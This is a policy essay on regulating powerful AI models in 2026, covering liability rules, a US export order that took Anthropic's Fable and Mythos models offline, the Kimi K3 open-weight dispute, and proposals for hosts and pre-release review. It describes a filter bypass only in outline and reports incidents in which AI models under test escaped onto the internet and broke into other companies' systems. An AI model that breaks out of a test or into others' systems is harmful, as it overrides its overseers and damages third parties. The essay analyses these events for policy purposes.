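|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive precautions would be best for society, but under strict liability the developer does best with the basic ones, at a total cost of $60 million including liability. A negligence rule that required the advanced precautions would improve on this, because the developer could spend $50 million on them and owe nothing. If courts instead required the comprehensive precautions, which cost $200 million, the developer would go back to the basic ones, so the higher standard would lead to less care. Open release makes this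 worse. If victims could trace only one disaster in ten to the developer, the total cost of choosing the basic precautions would fall to $15 million, and even the advanced ones would not be worth buying.

Ramakrishnan warns that after causing a disaster, a developer awaiting a judgment that would bankrupt it could gamble on a riskier model that might earn enough to save it.

He considers several ways for legislatures to strengthen liability. Developers could owe extra damages if they failed to investigate and disclose harms or did not hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer took and that might have prevented the harm. Under this rule, competitors could be judged against OpenAI's test of a tampered gpt-oss or Moonshot's removal of hacking material. But these penalties depend on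 a successful lawsuit, so they would have the least effect on releases that victims cannot trace.

Ramakrishnan wants advance regulation as well as injury law. If the law required developers to investigate their models, they could not protect themselves by staying ignorant, and the penalty for skipping a test would not depend on finding the attacker's computer. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that injury law was the best way to regulate AI, because detailed regulation might be premature while highly dangerous abilities had yet to appear, but he now writes that those abilities are appearing.

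## The United States in 2026: export orders on hosted models and the dispute over Kimi K3

Injury law acts long after a model is released. In June 2026 the federal government used export law instead, and two of the world's most capable hosted models went offline within hours. In July the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model about three months behind the best hosted ones, and American officials had no comparable way to shut it down.

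### The rule of January 2025

A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and some model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Gomes points out that the rule exempted any model whose weights were already public.

The exemption made sense for enforcement, because export controls work by stopping things at the border, and people in any country can already download a published file. But it oddly meant that a company might need permission to share private weights with one partner in Singapore, yet needed none to release them to everyone, including foreign armies.

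The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. A year later, Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, wrote that officials were not enforcing the control on weights. The department therefore had no working rule written for the purpose when it next acted against an AI model.

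### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the public and had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

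Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Based on those results, the bypass added no marginal risk.

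Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and its tests covered only the technique in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried that one bypass would lead to others. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. He told a House committee that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, because the law does not require a review for this type of letter.

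Even if the officials were right about the danger, their speed is hard to justify, because a developer can still switch off a hosted model a few days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. When a licensing system restricts speech, American courts require safeguards including a hearing and a deadline for a decision, and the order provided neither.

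### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One lets BIS place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither ground obviously supports a rule that also covered Canadian civilians.

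The theory also required the government to treat the model itself as a controlled technology and letting someone use it as an export. The January 2025 rule had controlled weights, and according to Mayer Brown, BIS had never before treated a model as the controlled item. If someone abroad used the model, it would count as having left the country even though its weights had stayed on the company's servers. For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

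Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second step weak. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights, architecture or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

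The government's best answer is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A Chinese laboratory that asks Fable enough questions can reproduce some of its abilities without access to the weights. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that a skilled engineer can also reconstruct something like an ordinary program's source code from its object code, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

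Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

The theory fits open weights better than hosted access in one respect, because the weights are the technology and giving them to someone would almost certainly count as releasing it. But export rules exempt material that its owner has made widely available. The essay suggests that Anthropic could have invoked this exemption. The exemption fits Moonshot much better, because Moonshot let anyone copy its weights, while Anthropic kept its own secret. American export law can therefore restrict weights only until someone publishes them.

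### What the shutdown cost

Nobody has published a dollar estimate of the order's effects. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. The clearest complaints came from people who defend computer networks. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter from nearly 150 security leaders asking the administration to reverse the order. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," he said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

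His point was that if a company can lose a whole product because its model read a program and fixed its flaws, it has a reason to make the next model refuse. Such requests are ordinary defensive work, and according to Anthropic the Amazon researchers had asked for essentially that. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". That is true of attackers who already had an open model with no filters, but the order also cut off those who used Fable.

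The security leaders' fear came partly true when the models returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it admits that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. These mistaken blocks affect lawful users and will continue for longer than the 18-day shutdown did.

Foreign defenders waited longest to regain access to Mythos. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners use it again, and Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. Four days later the company was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

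### The voluntary review

The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable new models, and computing power for testing them. None of these commitments has much to do with nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it remained unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreigners, which was the whole legal basis of the order. The government seems to have used export law because it was available rather than because it suited the problem.

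An executive order of 2 June sets the wider framework. It calls for federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on trusted partners who may use it early. In a similar arrangement that month, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request.

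The scheme is voluntary only to the extent that a company can decline without consequences. Kessler told the House committee that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers now knew this. A developer with a hosted model therefore has to satisfy an unpublished standard. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that officials would not disclose how the scheme works. Vinals Musquera and Brennen blame this sort of rule for discouraging investment, because a developer cannot tell before spending the money which faults would make it lose the product. Anthropic warned that if any narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

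According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the scheme apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, the government reviews only the models it could recall.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and let people use it through the company's own servers. It published the weights on 27 July, as promised. K3 placed close behind the best American models in independent rankings and first in one test of web programming. Moonshot said the model still trailed the most powerful closed models.

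Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models secretly and on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren (2026) reports both statements in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Lawfare reports that Washington was also discussing whether to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

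It is unclear how much K3 owes to distillation. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that the model's performance could not "be explained away by distillation". His view carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite. The researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks distillation matters less than officials suppose. In November an unnamed American official told Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

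People in the dispute often confused the accusation that Moonshot had copied from American models with the separate fear that K3 would be misused. If K3 can break into a company's network, it is just as dangerous whether Moonshot copied that ability or developed it independently. If Moonshot did copy from American models, their developers are well placed to respond, because they can watch for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions.

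Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations answered with an open letter against broad restrictions on open models. The three best-known signatories all had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft rents out computers to run them, and Meta has published several of its own. MacCarthy thinks an industry campaign, led by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association, helped keep open models out of the government's review.

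An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Many readers took this to mean OpenAI and Anthropic, but the claim, as Uren relays it, names neither company. Their public positions do not amount to a call for a ban. OpenAI has published open-weight models itself. Anthropic asked in June for binding rules that apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models, and it has often warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models. Equal rules would still suit a company that sells hosted models, because they would burden its cheaper rivals too.

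Some opponents of open weights argue that free models discourage investment in the next generation, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training may soon face a free competitor. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects this as a misunderstanding of how markets create value. The argument could hold in principle, as it does for drugs without patents, but the leading American companies increased their spending throughout the two years in which open models came close to theirs.

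In September three American security agencies accused Moonshot and five other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026), but such a warning does not prevent anyone from downloading a model. Two months later, despite the threats, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, whose training data it had filtered to limit hacking. The same day Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, was still asking what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. In December Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, described American technology controls as at a crossroads between bargaining with China and stricter enforcement on chips and computing power, and thought a middle course more likely than either.

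### Four proposals for models like K3

Khawam argues that developers lose control once weights are public, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The table shows where each main proposal would apply.

| Proposal | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put Moonshot on the Entity List, or impose sanctions | Moonshot and its suppliers | Everyone who has the weights | Small for a listing, larger for sanctions |
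| Set conditions for hosting the model | Cloud companies and their customers | People with their own hardware, and hosts abroad | Higher prices, or the loss of the service |
| Make download sites and clouds block dangerous models | Casual users and most businesses | Anyone with a copy or access to a foreign site | The loss of research and of private use |
| Review open and closed models equally before release | Developers who want the American market | Developers who do not | A delay of some weeks |

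### Listing the company

Exporters need a licence to send controlled American goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Listing Moonshot would restrict exports to the company, but a student in Ohio could still download K3 without breaking any rule. A listing could make Moonshot's next model harder to train if the company depends on American chips or software, but other Chinese laboratories could continue as before.

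Treasury sanctions would go further by barring Americans from all dealings with the company, including paying for its hosted service. Americans might still be allowed to use a free copy of its weights, because the main sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials" and, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, a model and its outputs arguably qualify.

Listing Moonshot is therefore a reasonable penalty for copying, if the government can prove that the company did it, but a poor way to reduce misuse. It would also end a pause in which, according to S&P Global, BIS had added no organisations to its list between October 2025 and July, the longest gap since 2008.

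### Conditions on hosts

Most people who use K3 rent it from a host because it is so large. Hosts are therefore the most promising place to regulate the model after release, since they can restore much of the control a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Truth on the Market opposes export controls but agrees that policymakers should focus on the firms that provide access to models.

The effect of a rule depends on the condition it sets for hosts. Requiring hosts to refuse obvious requests to attack someone's network, and to keep records for the police, would have little effect on honest customers. Making hosts liable for anything a Chinese model does could lead them to drop Chinese models altogether, as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers, because a host that charges low prices earns little from each customer. A condition based on a model's country of origin would also miss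 an American model that was equally good at hacking.

Well-resourced attackers could avoid any such rule by buying their own hardware or renting it abroad, and criminals who can run a model of this size are likely to have the resources to do so. Hosting rules would mainly stop opportunists, which is still useful because cheap access to hacking skill is much of what open models add to the risk. The rules would become less effective as models shrink, because opportunists won't need a host once a model with K3's abilities can run on an office computer.

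### Duties on download sites and clouds

MacCarthy wants the government to ban open models that fail a safety review, and to enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. Critics reply that people copy weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only the law-abiding. MacCarthy compares this objection to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and points out that gun laws still save lives.

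The comparison with guns is only partly right. A ban would work on ordinary businesses, which do not look for software on criminal forums, and it would deter many casual wrongdoers. But someone has to make and smuggle each gun, while a single surviving copy of a model can supply everybody. The file's size is not much of an obstacle, since K3's nearly 3 terabytes take less than seven hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

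Timing therefore matters more than the choice of site. A ban might keep a model rare if the site blocks it before anyone has downloaded it, but a month later thousands of people may already have it. Sites can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but changing one weight changes the fingerprint, and Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. A duty to block a short list of named files would cost sites little, but a duty to find every dangerous derivative would be very expensive, and a cautious site might respond by refusing uploads from people it does not know, such as students.

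Researchers who study how models fail would lose the most from a ban because they need the weights. Exempting them would require someone to decide who counts as a researcher. MacCarthy accepts that the main gap is companies and servers outside American jurisdiction, and he hopes cooperation with China will address it.

### Equal review before release

MacCarthy also argues that the reasons for reviewing closed models apply to open models. His best example is Meta, which disclosed in August that Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would let more people change the model. MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to test it less thoroughly for that reason.

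That seems right, and the case is stronger than he makes it. The review should test what the model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the objection that testing is pointless because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model. His own answer is weaker. He says people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation, but a host can stop the fine-tuning, and distillation produces a different and usually weaker model.

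He also cites a researcher who asked a Chinese open model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that the instructions would work or that they went beyond a textbook. A proper review would have to check both.

Equal review should mean holding hosted and open models to the same limit on danger, even if the procedures differ. Reviewers could count good filters and monitoring in a hosted model's favor but would have to judge an open model without them, so some models would be fit to host but not to publish. This difference arises because developers cannot take back an open model once they publish it, though they would call the difference discrimination.

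A 30-day review would cause only a modest delay. K3's weights came out 11 days after its announcement, so a review that began with the announcement would have delayed them by 19 days. On Raschka's figures, K3 would then have been 114 days behind the best closed models instead of 95. The delay would hardly have hurt a student waiting for the weights, and it would have given defenders almost three more weeks to prepare. A review would do more harm if reviewers were slow or the standard were secret, and the government's present scheme gives little reassurance that the standard would be public.

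The main weakness is that Moonshot does not need Washington's permission. It would submit its models only if American customers mattered enough to it, and the sole penalty for refusing would be a ban that could only be enforced through hosts and download sites. Meta and other American developers would have to submit theirs. An essay in Just Security argues that simply shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. A 30-day review is much less restrictive than a shutdown, but it would have the same effect if American developers always failed its standard and Chinese developers ignored it. MacCarthy replies that making review a condition of access to the American market would give Washington something to bargain with.

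### China's draft controls

Only China's government could make Moonshot wait, and in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) judged that it had not yet decided how to balance AI development and security. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that the world should encourage open source, which many people took as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their models. Webster notes that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and that Chinese rules on generative AI give development and security equal emphasis. Uren thought that a government so concerned with order would not tolerate increasingly dangerous free models for long.

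On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order in June treated this kind of use as an export.

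The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or published papers, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. If the final text keeps this distinction, anyone abroad could go on using K3, but a later model might need a licence for its first release if it were on the list. Unlike Washington, Beijing could then block a model before its release, which is the only time such a block works. It could use this power to hold back models that are good at hacking, which is one of the ministry's stated aims, or to keep the best Chinese models for Chinese firms.

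So far the exemption seems to matter more than the control. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Moonshot still published the weights of K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared, but this is weak evidence because it is unclear whether the draft would cover that model. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

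The draft is a reminder to anyone who builds on Chinese models that China's government can restrict their open release. A licence requirement could not take back weights they already have, but it could stop the supply of new ones. Uren quotes a director at Z.AI who explained in 2025 that his company published its models to win acceptance abroad: "I think it is necessary to be open right now". His phrase "right now" does not rule out a different decision later.

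### Whether strict rules for hosted models favour open ones

If the government restricts only the models it can recall, users and developers may switch to those it cannot. The best evidence that users do so comes from a single incident in July, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but this required submitting real attack commands, and the models' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff instead ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data outside the company.

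The developers chose to use the filters that blocked Hugging Face, and no law required them. But the June order had the same effect on a larger scale, because it led Anthropic to install a stricter filter. Defenders are particularly likely to switch to models they run themselves, since their work looks like an attack and they often have the skill to do so.

Customers abroad have a different reason to look elsewhere, since Washington might cut them off again. An essay in Lawfare argues that the order damaged their trust, and it cites sales pitches that Sakana, a Japanese AI company, and Palantir, an American one, made in the following weeks. The pitches show that the two companies think customers are worried, but they don't show that customers have switched. Those who do leave may choose another hosted model, which would be easier for most of them than running an open one.

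Attackers can switch to open models, which reduces the benefit of restricting hosted ones, though by less than critics of the June order imply. In the government tests of July, the best hosted models completed a simulated attack in at least six attempts out of ten, and K3 did so in one out of ten. Suppose better filters on hosted models turn away 100 attackers who would each have had a 60% chance of success. If the attackers have no alternative, the filters prevent 60 successful attacks. If they all switch to K3, ten succeed and the filters prevent 50. But if they all switch to an open model that succeeds five times in ten, the filters prevent only ten. Restrictions on hosted models keep most of their benefit while open models are well behind, and lose it as the gap closes. The harm to defenders whose requests the filters refuse does not shrink in the same way.

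Developers have less reason to switch than users do. Suppose Heron, the imaginary developer, expects its hosted model to earn $50 million a month for a year. A review that delays the release by a month would cost it at most $50 million. If it published the weights to avoid the review and half its customers left for cheaper hosts, it would lose $300 million. The exemption would tempt only a developer that expected to earn little from hosting or had already decided to publish. That may be why there is so little evidence of developers publishing weights to avoid review. Meta is moving from a closed model to an open one, but MacCarthy treats this as a business decision and does not suggest that Meta wanted to escape review.

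The hosts of open models should be able to provide better evidence, because they know how many requests they handled each day in June. A jump after the 12th among customers who had been using Fable would show substitution directly. It would have to be compared with any change among customers who had never used Fable, because the use of open models was growing quickly anyway. A change lasting 18 days might still not show much about what customers would do if they expected such orders every year.
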